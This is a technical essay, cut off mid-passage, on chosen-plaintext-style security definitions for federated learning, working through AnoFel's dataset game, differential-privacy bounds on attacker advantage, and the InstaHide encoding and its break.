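# Chosen-plaintext security definitions for federated learning, and how realistic their oracles are

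## Federated learning, the chosen-plaintext game and three kinds of access

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change, its update, to a central server, which combines the updates into a new version of the model. Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced the term in 2016 with mobile devices in mind. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" classifier among the early uses, along with proposals in drug discovery and medical records where whole organisations would be the clients.

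In federated learning, data stays with its owner, but the updates depend on the data and the model depends on the updates, so anyone who sees either may learn something about the records. To define how much leakage is too much, some researchers have borrowed a kind of game from cryptography. An attacker picks inputs, queries an oracle (a box that answers a stated kind of query without showing how) and then tries to tell which of two datasets the system used. The system meets the definition if the attacker fails. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) surveyed such games in machine learning in *SoK* and found no established standard for them. Even for a single attacker goal, they found variants whose small differences can change what the definition means.

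### One round of training

Training repeats the same kind of round many times. The server selects some clients (a phone may qualify only while it is idle, charging and on wi-fi) and sends them the current model with a program for training it. Each client runs the program on its own data and computes an update. The server collects the updates, or just their total, and applies them to the shared model. The next round starts from the changed model. For phones, Avent and colleagues give typical figures of 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds per model.

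In the simplest version, the update is a gradient, which gives the rate at which the error changes as each adjustable number in the model increases. A model with one such number, w, can show most of what matters here. The model predicts y as wx, its error on a record (x, y) is the squared loss (wx − y)², and training starts at w = 1. The gradient is then 2x(wx − y).

Client A holds the single record (2, 5). The model predicts 2 where the right answer is 5, and A's gradient is 2 · 2 · (2 − 5) = −12. Client B holds (1, 4), and its gradient is 2 · 1 · (1 − 4) = −6. The server averages the two to −9 and moves w in the opposite direction with a step size of 0.1, so w goes from 1 to 1.9. The prediction for A's record rises from 2 to 3.8 and the prediction for B's from 1 to 1.9, both closer to the right answers.

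### The chosen-plaintext game

The chosen-plaintext game comes from cryptography, where two parties share a secret key and an attacker wants to read their messages. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker can obtain encryptions of messages it chooses. The game runs as follows.

1. A challenger draws a secret key and keeps it.
2. The attacker sends messages to an encryption oracle and receives the ciphertexts. It may choose each message in the light of the earlier answers.
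3. The attacker names two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
4. The challenger flips a coin to get a secret bit b, encrypts m_b and hands over the result.
5. The attacker may query the oracle again, even with m₀ or m₁ themselves, and then guesses b.

A blind guess is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is defined as |Pr[correct] − 1/2|, which runs from 0 to 1/2. The definition uses the absolute value because an attacker who is reliably wrong could simply reverse its answers. A scheme passes if no attacker with feasible computing time and a feasible number of queries gets more than a negligible advantage. Many authors, including Bellare and Rogaway in their lecture notes *Symmetric Encryption*, double the figure so that it runs from 0 to 1. An attacker who is right 75 percent of the time has an advantage of 0.25 on the first scale and 0.5 on the doubled one, so readers comparing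 results have to check which scale each author uses.

In the chosen-plaintext game, the attacker has to tell two messages apart, because it is too weak to require only that nobody can recover the whole message. Katz and Lindell's textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (2023) gives the example of a scheme that reveals 90 percent of every message, which would meet that weaker requirement as long as the last tenth stayed hidden. But an employment contract is mostly standard text, so if the salary falls in the exposed part, the encryption protects nothing worth hiding. A scheme that is secure under the game cannot leak the salary, because if it did, an attacker could win by choosing two contracts that differ only in the salary.

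The game also rules out any scheme that keeps no running state and always encrypts the same message to the same ciphertext. The attacker asks the oracle for an encryption of m₀, compares it with the challenge, and is right every time. Bellare and Rogaway show why this matters with the example of a missile command centre that only ever sends "fire" or "don't fire". An eavesdropper who sees a missile take off after one ciphertext can read every later message without finding the key, because with only two possible messages, telling them apart is the same as reading them.

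### Why cryptographers give the attacker an oracle

In public-key encryption, the attacker can encrypt any message it likes because the encryption key is public. An attacker who lacks the secret key in symmetric encryption can't do this, so *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 2000) gives it an oracle that encrypts messages of its choice. Katz and Lindell admit that this looks odd, asking, "When do parties encrypt and decrypt whatever an adversary wishes?"

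The usual example of a chosen-plaintext attack comes from the Battle of Midway. In early 1942 US Navy codebreakers had solved enough of a Japanese naval code to know that a large attack was coming in June, but the messages gave its target only as "AF". The analysts at Pearl Harbor believed AF was Midway Island. Others thought of Samoa, Hawaii or the American west coast. According to NSA's *Water Shortage* (2021), a plan came out of a conversation between Joseph Rochefort, who ran the codebreaking unit, and the analyst Jasper Holmes. The garrison on Midway would send an unencrypted false report of trouble with its water supply. Japanese listeners picked up the report and passed it to Tokyo in code. On 22 May the Navy's station in Melbourne published a translation, in which the unit at AF had only enough water for two weeks.

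The story has been embellished over time, but its core is sound. In *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway*, Parker recalls that he had searched the Pacific command's message files for his official history of the battle and had written that "no direct evidence exists" for the episode. Donald Showers, a retired admiral, then wrote to say that he had been sitting at the next desk when Holmes proposed the ruse. Parker now treats the episode as established, with the Melbourne report as support. He also dates the first identification of AF as Midway to 13 March, so the false message settled an argument between Pearl Harbor and Washington about a guess that was already two months old. If anything, this makes the episode a better illustration of the game, because the Americans had a short list of candidates and used a single query to tell them apart. They had no machine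 that would encrypt anything they fed it, so they had to invent news that a Japanese listening post would think worth reporting.

*Constructing Secure Encryption Schemes*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, describes a similar British case. The British laid mines at chosen positions, knowing that the Germans would find them and send the locations home in code. This gave the codebreakers at Bletchley Park ciphertexts whose contents they knew. The slides stress that wartime codebreakers picked their messages after seeing the ciphertext they wanted to break, which is why the game lets the attacker adapt its queries as it goes.

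A second reason for giving the attacker an oracle is that a system that withstands a powerful attacker also withstands a more limited one, as the university handout *Formal Models for Cryptography* points out. A designer who proves security against an attacker with an oracle therefore need not predict exactly how much influence real attackers will have.

The argument holds only if the stronger attacker can do everything the weaker one can. An attacker with a generous oracle but no knowledge of the other clients' data is not stronger than one with that knowledge and no oracle, so a proof against the first does not cover the second. The argument also applies only to proofs. Allowing the attacker an oracle that nobody could have in practice makes a proof more impressive, but an attack that needs such an oracle is less alarming. Katz and Lindell also note that a scheme built to withstand the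 strongest attack may be less efficient than one that is sufficient for its purpose. In federated learning, stronger protection often reduces accuracy, as with differential privacy, which usually relies on added noise to limit how much any one client can affect the result.

### Three kinds of access

An attacker on federated learning may have access to raw private data, to one client's update, or only to the public effect of the updates on the shared model. These three kinds of access are quite different in the example with A and B.

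With raw access to A's data, the attacker has the record (2, 5), so there is nothing left to protect. With access to A's update, the attacker has the number −12. The server has this access in the basic protocol, because the clients send it their gradients. From −12, the attacker can tell that A's record lies on the curve y = x + 6/x, but not where on the curve. For example, (1, 7) also gives 2 · 1 · (1 − 7) = −12. With access to the public effect, the attacker sees w go from 1 to 1.9. If it also knows the step size and the number of clients, it can work out that the gradients add up to −18, but it can't tell from that total whether they are −12 and −6 or, for example, −10 and −8.

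However, an adversary can combine these kinds of access. Suppose the observer of the public effect also knows B's record. It can compute B's gradient, −6, and subtract it from the sum, −18, to get A's update exactly. This observer is realistic because B could be one, since it knows its own data and receives the new model if the server selects it for the next round. Secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates, would not stop B, because B needs only the sum. More clients would protect A, because in a round of a hundred, the same subtraction requires the data or the updates of the other ninety-nine.

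### What a second query adds

The game carries over to this setting with datasets in place of messages. The attacker names two datasets that A might hold, a coin flip decides which one A gets, training runs, and the attacker guesses which it was from what its access lets it see. Salem and colleagues point out that the game measures the worst case when the attacker chooses the datasets and the average case when they are drawn at random. For example, if the attacker names (2, 5) and (1, 4) and sees A's gradient, it sees either −12 or −6 and always wins. If a random draw had produced (2, 5) and (1, 7), the gradient would be −12 either way and the attacker could only guess.

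Computing a plain gradient requires no secret key, so anyone who knows the model can compute the gradient of any candidate record without an oracle, much as anyone can encrypt under a public key. The useful query makes A compute again on the same hidden record at a different value of w, which the attacker cannot do alone. Ordinary training answers this query when A takes part in the next round. The table shows three records that A might hold while B keeps (1, 4).

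| A's record | A's gradient at w = 1 | w after round 1 | A's gradient at w = 1.9 | w after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | −12 | 1.9 | −4.8 | 2.35 |
| (1, 7) | −12 | 1.9 | −10.2 | 2.62 |
| (−2, −5) | −12 | 1.9 | −4.8 | 2.35 |

After one round, the attacker cannot distinguish (2, 5) from (1, 7). After two rounds, it can distinguish them using A's gradient or, if it knows B's record, using only the change in the shared model. One more query raises its advantage on that pair from 0 to the maximum of 1/2.

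Reconstruction is harder, because the attacker has no candidates and must produce the record itself. The gradient is 2wx² − 2xy, so when w rises by 0.9, the gradient rises by 1.8x². Between the two rounds it rose by 7.2, from −12 to −4.8, so x² = 4. The record is therefore (2, 5) or (−2, −5), and the attacker cannot use further rounds to tell which, because both give the same gradient at every w. If A holds several records, reconstruction is harder still, because the summed gradients reveal only the total of x² and the total of xy over the dataset. For example, the records (2, 5) and (1, 4) give totals of 5 and 14, and so do (2, 6) and (1, 2).

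An attacker who can reconstruct the data can also distinguish two candidates, but the example shows that the reverse isn't true. Proving that no attacker can distinguish them is therefore stronger than proving that none can reconstruct the data, while an attack that only distinguishes may leave most of the data safe. The example has only one parameter, which makes reconstruction look harder than it often is. Real models have many parameters, and each gradient contains one number for each. *Secure Weighted Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments in which attackers recovered training images pixel by pixel, and text token by token, from shared gradients.

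Cryptographers track the number of queries for the same reason. Bellare and colleagues count queries separately from computing time because real pairs of plaintext and ciphertext are usually harder to obtain than local computation. They also construct a scheme in which the attacker's advantage depends heavily on the number of queries. It encrypts properly except that, with probability 1/q, it sends a message in the clear. An attacker who gets a single challenge gains an advantage of at most about 1/q from this flaw, on a scale that runs to 1. For q = 1,000, that is about 0.001, so the scheme looks nearly perfect. In another version of the game, the attacker submits a pair of messages with every query, and one secret bit decides throughout which of the two the oracle encrypts. After q queries, the attacker has an advantage of at least 0.63, which means the same scheme is broken.

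Whether a real attacker gets a second query depends on the deployment. Avent and colleagues expect a phone to take part only once in a given training task, so the table's second round may never happen for the phone's owner. A hospital or a bank in a small federation may take part in every round, on much the same data each time. Salem and colleagues write a query limit into the oracle, and hold that the access a game grants should ideally match what real attackers have. Anyone assessing a definition of this kind therefore has to ask who would really have access to the oracle, and for how many queries.

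## A dataset-guessing game for a whole federated system: AnoFel

*AnoFel* (Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi, 2023) defines security through a game in which the attacker interacts with an entire federated system through one oracle. The attacker can enrol clients, make them train, read the new model after each round and take over participants. It then chooses two datasets, a new client trains on one of them, and the attacker guesses which. This is one of the fullest adaptations of the chosen-plaintext game to federated learning.

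AnoFel is a system for training on data so sensitive that merely taking part could reveal, for example, that a client has a particular disease. Clients encrypt their updates and post them on a public bulletin board. A committee of aggregators adds up the updates with homomorphic encryption, which allows addition without decryption. At least t committee members must then cooperate to decrypt the total for the server. The published version of *AnoFel* (Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi, 2025) keeps the definition but limits how many participants the attacker can take over. It also has the aggregators, rather than the clients, add the privacy noise.

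### The five queries and the game

The oracle keeps track of the whole system and answers five queries.

- Setup creates the bulletin board and the public parameters, including those for the privacy noise. It runs only once.
- Register adds a client together with its dataset, or an aggregator committee together with its public key. A certifier, such as a hospital, must have signed the dataset. The attacker can register as many parties as it likes.
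- Train makes a registered client compute an update on its dataset and post it, again without any limit.
- Access returns the updated model, once per round and only at the end of the round.
- Corrupt puts a client or an aggregator under the attacker's control. In the 2025 version, the attacker can take all but two of the clients and at most t − 1 aggregators, one fewer than decryption requires.

The attacker therefore has raw access to the data of every client it registers or corrupts. It sees other clients' updates only in encrypted form, on the board. It sees the public effect through the access query, as any AnoFel participant can, because the server posts the current model on the board at the start of each round.

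The dataset game runs as follows.

1. The challenger flips a coin to get a secret bit b.
2. The challenger runs setup.
3. The attacker uses the oracle as it likes and then names two datasets, D₀ and D₁, with valid certificates for both.
4. The challenger registers a new client with D_b and makes it train.
5. The attacker goes on using the oracle. It can make the new client train again and read the model after each round.
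6. The attacker guesses b. A correct guess counts only if the new client is honest, at least two honest clients took part in every round, and those clients stayed honest until the end.

A system meets the definition if every attacker with feasible computing time wins with probability at most 1/2 + γ + negl(λ). The last term is negligible, and the designer can shrink it by raising the security parameter λ, which governs key length, among other things. The term γ allows for what the trained model itself reveals, which longer keys don't reduce, and is measured as an advantage over random guessing, on a scale from 0 to 1/2.

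The security proof for AnoFel handles the two terms separately. To learn b from the bulletin board, the attacker would have to break the commitment, which is a sealed record of the client's dataset; the zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the dataset, that a certifier signed it; or the encryption of the update, which has to be secure under the chosen-plaintext game. Each of these attacks succeeds only with negligible probability. For the access query, the security proof relies on γ.

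### The argument for letting the attacker choose datasets

The dataset game protects a single patient in a hospital's records, because the attacker can name two datasets that differ only in that patient. The chosen-plaintext game protects the salary in an employment contract in the same way. Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi point out that the dataset game therefore covers membership inference, in which an attacker tests whether a known record was in the training data. The attacker can try records from D₀ and D₁ on the finished model to see which set the client used.

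The attacker in the game also resembles an ordinary participant. It never reads the new client's data, but it has two hypotheses about that data, contributes data of its own and sees the resulting model. A hospital in a consortium can do all of this, and it may have a good idea of which patients a neighbouring hospital treats. Salem and colleagues likewise assume that malicious clients can fully inspect a model on clients' devices, including its internal numbers.

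The comparison with encryption fails for the output, because a trained model must depend on the data to be useful to everyone who receives it, whereas a ciphertext should be useless to anyone without the key. In the one-parameter example, suppose A holds either (2, 5), with a gradient of −12, or (2, 4), with a gradient of −8. B holds (1, 4), with a gradient of −6. Training moves w from 1 to 1.9 in the first case and to 1.7 in the second. An attacker who knows B's record can calculate both values in advance and always wins.

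Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi describe γ = 0 and α = 0 as the ideal case, where α is the permitted error compared with a model trained openly on the same data. No system that learns from its clients can reach it. If α = 0, then w is exactly 1.9 or exactly 1.7, and the attacker's advantage is 1/2. The designer has to accept some error in the model to bring γ below 1/2.

### What the second honest client hides

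The rule about two honest clients addresses rounds in which the new client trains alone, because the change in the model would then reveal its update directly. With a second honest client, the attacker sees only a sum of updates, and how much that sum hides depends on what the attacker knows about the second client.

Suppose the attacker knows only that B holds (1, 4) or (1, 6), with equal probability, so that B's gradient is −6 or −10. If A's gradient is −12, the sum is −18 or −22. If A's gradient is −8, the sum is −14 or −18. The attacker can identify A's record from −22 or −14 but has to guess at −18, so it wins 75 percent of the time. A's record is harder to identify when the sum includes more clients whose data the attacker doesn't know. If 99 other clients have independent gradients with a standard deviation of 5, their sum has a standard deviation of about 50. A's two possible gradients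 differ by only 4, so the attacker wins only about 52 percent of the time, even without added noise.

However, the register query lets the attacker choose a client's dataset without corrupting the client. It can register B with (1, 4), leave B honest and make both clients train. The round satisfies the two-client rule, yet the attacker can subtract −6 from the sum and win every time. It can do the same with 99 other clients. In their 2023 proof, Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi remark that the attacker can compute the updates that D₀ and D₁ would produce, because the model is public. The same holds for every other dataset it registers. Since the definition has to hold against every attacker, the two-client rule adds nothing to the guarantee for datasets, which has to come entirely from the noise behind γ.

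A real attacker would struggle to make the register query as defined, because it would need a certifier's signature on the data and would then have to get an honest party to train on it. But the attacker only needs to know what data the honest party trains on, and it may know this without the query. For example, two hospitals may have treated the same patients, or a client may be training on a public dataset.

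The register query also creates a problem in the definition's other game, which tests anonymity. The attacker names two honest clients, one of them trains, and the attacker guesses which one. The attacker's probability of winning must be at most 1/2 + negl(λ), with no γ term. But an attacker that registered both clients with different datasets could tell them apart by how the model changes. Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi reply that their anonymity property does not assume the attacker knows the clients' datasets, and they suggest adding γ to the bound if the attacker does. The oracle as defined lets the attacker know the datasets, so the bound needs either γ or a restriction on register queries.

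### Differential privacy and the most an attacker can win

AnoFel gets its γ from differential privacy, which compares what a randomised procedure outputs on two datasets that differ in a single record. A procedure K is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair D₀ and D₁ and every set R of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D₀) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[K(D₁) ∈ R] + δ.

The smaller ε is, the more alike the outputs are. The term δ allows for a small chance of failure. If δ is 0, no output is more than e^ε times as likely with one dataset as with the other.

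This caps the attacker's success. The coin flip makes the two datasets equally likely, so the odds start at 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, seeing an output multiplies the odds by the ratio of that output's probabilities under the two datasets, which is at most e^ε. Odds of e^ε to 1 correspond to a probability of e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Since this limit applies to every output, it also applies to the attacker's overall success rate, whatever method it uses. At ε = 1 the cap is 2.718/3.718, or 0.731, which makes γ 0.231.

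No general bound on the attacker's success rate at ε = 1 can be lower than 73.1 percent. A procedure that names the true dataset with probability 0.731 and the other one with probability 0.269 satisfies the definition at ε = 1, because the ratio of the two probabilities is e. An attacker who guesses the dataset it names is correct 73.1 percent of the time.

Noise on the sum of the gradients works in a similar way. Suppose the aggregators add Laplace noise of scale 4, whose probability density falls by a factor of e for every 4 units away from zero. The attacker subtracts B's −6 and gets either −12 or −8, plus the noise. These values are 4 apart, so no output is more than e times as likely under one as under the other, and ε is 1 for this pair. The attacker does best by guessing −12 if the result is below −10 and −8 if it is above. This guess is wrong only when the noise exceeds 2 in the wrong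 direction, which happens with probability ½e^(−2/4), or 0.303, so the attacker wins 69.7 percent of the time. This is a little below the cap because the attacker's odds of being right are less than e to 1 when the result falls between −12 and −8.

The noise makes the model less accurate. With two clients and a step size of 0.1, it moves w by 0.2 on average, which is as large as the difference between the models for the two datasets. With a hundred clients, the same noise moves w by only 0.004, because the server divides the total by a hundred. Adding clients therefore reduces the loss of accuracy, but it doesn't improve protection against an attacker who knows the other ninety-nine records, because that attacker still faces noise of scale 4 when looking for A's gradient.

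Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi tested AnoFel with ε = 0.9 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Compared with training without noise, accuracy fell by 0.05 to 0.22 percent on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and by 0.79 to 3.68 percent on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. It fell by 8.11 to 12.27 percent on the harder TinyImageNet.

### Published formulas for the advantage

The cap for these settings comes from a theorem by Humphries and colleagues, which Salem and colleagues call the tightest known bound. It limits the advantage, measured on the scale that runs to 1, to (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1), so γ is half of that. With AnoFel's settings, γ is 0.211, which means an attacker can guess correctly at most 71.1 percent of the time when the two datasets differ in one record.

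In 2023, Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi used a different formula, also citing Humphries and colleagues: γ ≤ (1 − e^(−ε) + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1). At ε = 1 and δ = 0, this limits γ to 0.170 and the success rate to 67.0 percent, but the attacker in the Laplace example wins 69.7 percent of the time. The bound also falls towards zero as ε grows, which would mean that removing the noise protects the data. A minus sign may be missing, because with e^(−ε) instead of e^ε in the denominator, the formula agrees with the theorem when δ = 0 and γ is measured on the scale that runs to 1. The 2025 version drops the formula and leaves an exact expression for γ out of scope.

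Kammüller (2025), in *Formalisation of Security for Federated Learning with DP and Attacker Advantage*, formalised the same relationship in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks mathematical proofs by computer. His model covers the distribution of data to the clients, the return of their gradients and the server's averaging. The attacker sees the public model and must guess which of two datasets, differing in one record, it was trained on. The definition therefore includes the guessing step of the chosen-plaintext game but not the chosen queries, since the attacker has no oracle to query.

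Kammüller's theorem sets the advantage equal to 1 − 1/e^ε on the scale that runs to 1. At ε = 1 that means a success rate of 81.6 percent, which is above the cap of 73.1 percent, so the equation cannot hold in general. The printed proof relies on the two extremes: the advantage is 0 when ε is 0 and approaches 1 as ε grows. The bound of Humphries and colleagues has the same extremes but differs in between. Read as an upper limit, Kammüller's expression is correct but loose, so it understates the privacy guarantee, whereas the 2023 AnoFel formula overstates it once ε exceeds about 0.69.

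The table gives success rates for δ = 0.

| ε | Cap: e^ε/(1 + e^ε) | Best guess against Laplace noise | 2023 AnoFel formula | Isabelle theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.611 | 0.649 | 0.697 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.697 | 0.670 | 0.816 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.816 | 0.603 | 0.932 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.932 | 0.518 | 0.991 |

The Isabelle model also does not explain what provides the privacy. Its clients compute exact gradients without adding noise, and Kammüller describes the ε values as measurements based on empirical data. In his example, a swarm of satellites jointly learns to predict ground temperatures, and one satellite's data may include a secret site. He concludes that an attacker could not detect a sharp rise in temperature at that site. That conclusion depends on a small ε, but the protocol as he formalises it has no mechanism for keeping ε small.

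### Where the noise falls short of the game

AnoFel sets its noise level by how much one record can change a client's gradient. Each client scales down its gradient if necessary to keep the gradient's length below a threshold C. AnoFel then assumes that changing one record can move the gradient by at most 2C divided by the number of records in the client's dataset. But in step 3 of the game, the attacker can choose any two valid datasets. If the datasets are entirely different, their gradients can be up to 2C apart, which for a client with 100 records is 100 times the change used to set the noise.

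Differential privacy extends to datasets that differ in several records, but the guarantee weakens quickly, because ε becomes kε when they differ in k records. At ε = 0.9, ten different records bring it to 9, and the cap rises above 0.999. The proof therefore gives a useful γ only when D₀ and D₁ differ in one record or a few, but the game doesn't require this. This limitation matters for secrets about a dataset as a whole, such as the proportion of a hospital's patients who smoke. Salem and colleagues prove that a system can hide each individual record and still reveal such a statistical property.

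Repeated training weakens the guarantee in much the same way. Each round has fresh noise, so an attacker who sees several rounds can combine them, and in the simplest accounting the ε values add. Two rounds at ε = 1 raise the cap from 0.731 to 0.881, and ten rounds raise it above 0.9999. AnoFel compensates by multiplying the noise by the number of rounds in which a client exposes its update. The designer has to fix that number in advance, but the attacker in the game can call train any number of times. Limiting the number of queries would make the game consistent with the noise.

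The guarantee also depends on who adds the noise. In the 2023 version, each client adds a share of it, which gets smaller as the round includes more clients. An attacker knows the shares of the clients it has corrupted and can subtract them. In a round of 16 clients with 14 corrupt, only two shares remain, which is an eighth of the intended variance if the shares are equal. Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi describe this weakness in an earlier system by Truex and colleagues. In the 2025 version, they have the aggregators add the noise instead. Each aggregator's share is large enough that t honest aggregators together supply all the noise needed.

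The 2025 proof assumes that the aggregators are honest-but-curious. An aggregator that actively colluded with the server could omit the noise or tell the server how much it had added. Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi suggest that each aggregator could prove its noise correct without revealing it, but they leave this to future work.

### Chosen pairs and ordinary pairs

Because the attacker picks the datasets, γ has to cover the most revealing pair the attacker could find. Random draws measure the average risk instead. Salem and colleagues add a third option, a game about one fixed record, which measures the risk to that record. Their main example, a game by Yeom and colleagues, uses random draws. The challenger trains a model on a training set drawn from a population, then shows the attacker either a record from that set or a fresh draw from the population. The attacker must guess which it is.

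Many practitioners would object that chosen pairs exaggerate the danger. At ε = 8 the cap is 0.9997, so the worst-case guarantee is almost worthless. Yet *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) starts from the observation that such weak settings do stop practical attacks. The one-parameter example suggests why. If 4 is the largest possible difference between two gradients, ε = 8 requires Laplace noise of scale 0.5. The attacker can then tell −12 from −8 about 99 percent of the time. But two ordinary clients might hold (2, 4) and (2, 4.05), whose gradients are −8 and −8.2. The attacker can tell those apart only 59 percent of the time, even if it knows every other client's data. The worst-case guarantee likewise allows for an attacker who knows every training record except one, which few real attackers do.

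But averages hide outliers. Suppose that 99 of every 100 potential clients hold (2, 4) and one holds (2, 5), and that the system adds no noise. If the challenger draws both candidates at random, they differ only about 2 percent of the time, so the attacker wins 51 percent of games. The system looks almost perfectly private by this measure, even though the attacker can always tell the client with (2, 5) from any of the others. In medical data, that client may be the one patient with a rare disease.

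Salem and colleagues similarly note that a real attack can be no better than guessing overall but more accurate against particular people or groups. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues count an attack as successful if it identifies even a few members of the training set with very few false positives.

The two kinds of game therefore suit different purposes. A consortium that promises privacy to every patient needs a bound that covers the unusual ones. A researcher who wins the game on a hand-picked pair has shown that the promise fails for someone, but not how many patients are at risk. In both games, it also matters how the records relate to one another. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* notes that differential privacy guarantees become much weaker when records depend on each other. If ten records describe visits by the same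 patient, protecting each record separately protects the patient much less than if there were only one.

### Later games that concede the output

Several later definitions avoid γ by disallowing pairs that the permitted output would distinguish. This is common in functional encryption, where the holder of a special key learns only a chosen function of the encrypted data, such as a total. *Multi-client Functional Encryption for Set Intersection with Non-monotonic Access Structures* (2024) requires the attacker to name two sets of client messages that give the same result for every function key it will request. The attacker must also say at the start which clients it will corrupt.

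The attacker has more freedom in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning from Partial Decryption Verifiable Threshold Multi-Client Functional Encryption* (2025). It can submit any number of message pairs to the encryption oracle, as in the many-query game of Bellare and colleagues, and can corrupt clients during the game. The game ignores repeated queries for the same client and label, and does not count a win if a key the attacker requested is enough to tell the two sets of messages apart.

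If addition is the permitted function, such a game would exclude the pair from the AnoFel example, because the sums −18 and −14 differ. It would allow a pair of rounds in which A holds (2, 5) and B holds (1, 4) in the first, and A holds (1, 6) and B holds (2, 4) in the second. The gradients are −12 and −6 in the first round and −10 and −8 in the second, so both add up to −18. A system can hide this difference without any noise, and the attacker's advantage can be negligible. But the definition doesn't protect the sum or anything that can be worked out from it, including A's gradient if the attacker knows B's record.

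*PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) defines a more limited privacy guarantee. Clients prove that their updates comply with an agreed policy, for example that the model reaches a certain quality on a hospital's own data. The definition takes two private inputs that satisfy the same policy and lead to the same public information, and requires that nobody can tell from the verification messages which one the client used. If the update is public, the definition compares only datasets that produce the same update, such as (2, 5) and (1, 7), which both give −12 at w = 1. Keeping updates confidential during aggregation is a separate task, for which the designer can add other tools.

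*Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models* (2025) makes the server the attacker. The server chooses the model's parameters to target a particular record, receives the gradients that a client computes with them, and guesses a secret bit indicating whether the record was in the client's data. This game measures what one client's update reveals, while AnoFel's access query returns only the combined result.

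Salem and colleagues also consider games "not an immediate fit" for federated learning, because a game runs as a single sequence of steps, while the parties in federated learning work at the same time and can interact in many different orders. AnoFel's oracle avoids this problem by handling one query at a time and releasing the model only at the end of a round. As a result, the game cannot capture what an attacker learns from the timing of messages. Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi leave network traffic out of scope for anonymity, and note that clients that sit out a round would have to send dummy messages to hide who is training.

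## InstaHide: an encoding attacked for lack of indistinguishability

AnoFel protects an update after the client has computed it, whereas InstaHide scrambles the training images first, so the client computes its update from pictures that look like noise. Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, presented it as an addition to federated learning needing little extra computing, and argued that breaking it would be computationally infeasible. Within months, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, recovered the original images from a challenge Huang and colleagues had published. They also proved that any encoding useful for learning lets an attacker win a distinguishing game slightly more often than chance.

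### Mixing images and flipping signs

To encode a private image, the client picks a second private image and k − 2 images from a large public collection such as ImageNet. It averages all k images using random weights that add up to 1, then flips the sign of each pixel with probability 1/2. The label becomes a mixture of the two private labels in the same proportions.

Suppose k is 4, the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the four images have the values 0.8, −0.2, 0.5 and −0.6 at some pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. The weighted average is 0.3, so the encoding contains either 0.3 or −0.3 at that pixel. The client encodes each image again in every epoch (pass through the data), making fresh random choices each time. Huang and colleagues compare these choices to a one-time key.

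InstaHide reduces accuracy slightly. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached 94.8 percent accuracy, while InstaHide reached 90.7 percent with k = 4 and 89.8 percent with k = 6, and it increased training time by less than 5 percent. A differentially private method that Huang and colleagues used for comparison reached 72 percent.

Huang and colleagues argue for InstaHide's security in two steps. First, attackers in their scenario see only the gradients or activations (the intermediate values inside the network) that clients compute from encoded images. Anyone with the encodings and the model could compute these values too, so attackers learn no more than they could from the encodings, and training is safe if the encodings are. Second, they argue that the encodings are safe because an attacker would have to try every combination of k − 2 public images, which is 10¹⁴ combinations for ten million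 public images and k = 4. They also conjecture that an attacker could not even tell which encodings came from the same image.

The evidence for the second half was weak. The hardness argument applies to worst-case lists of numbers, and photographs are far from the worst case. The sign flips add no security, since an attacker can remove them by taking absolute values. *InstaHide* acknowledges in a footnote that the two operations are equivalent. Carlini (2020), in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, illustrates this with a photograph of a cat that looks like static after the sign flips but is recognizable again after taking absolute values. He also objects that Huang and colleagues called their encodings "indistinguishable" based on overlapping histograms and a statistical test, without a proof.

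### Two games without an oracle

*InstaHide* contained no formal definition of privacy, so Carlini and colleagues wrote two games of their own.

- In the dataset game, the attacker picks a labelling rule, two images with the same label under that rule, and all the other records. The challenger flips a coin to decide which of the two images joins the other records, encodes the whole dataset and hands over the result.
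- In the instance game, the attacker picks a labelling rule, two images with the same label and a distribution of images. The challenger draws the other ingredients from that distribution and hands over a single encoding that contains one of the two images.

In both games the attacker then guesses which image the challenger used. The dataset game gives the attacker less freedom than AnoFel's game does, because the datasets differ in only one record and the labels don't reveal which dataset was used. The attacker has no encoding oracle but doesn't need one, because InstaHide has no lasting secret key and anyone can encode any image, as with public-key encryption.

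Released encodings even act as an oracle for training. Carlini and colleagues point out that a server holding one party's encodings can combine them with its own data and train as many different models as it likes. Cryptographic protocols for joint computation prevent this, but they need more than one round of messages.

### From an accurate model to one visible record

The first theorem concerns the dataset game. If a method of encoding and learning produces models with at least 51 percent accuracy, some attacker can, with probability 1/2 + Ω(1/n), tell apart the encodings of two datasets that differ in one record. The number of records is n, and Ω(1/n) means at least some fixed multiple of 1/n.

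The theorem requires two labelling rules that each assign the label 1 to half of all images. The second rule must differ from both the first and its exact opposite, and the method must be able to learn both the first rule and its opposite. The encoder must also get information about the rule only from the dataset, because an encoder that already had the rule could output it and discard the data.

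For example, the first rule might label animals 1 and objects 0, and the second might label outdoor pictures 1 and indoor pictures 0.

1. The attacker trains a model on the encodings and tests it on fresh images. If the original labels followed the animal rule, the model agrees with that rule at least 51 percent of the time. If they followed the opposite rule, it agrees at most 49 percent of the time. With enough test images, the attacker can nearly always tell which rule the dataset followed.
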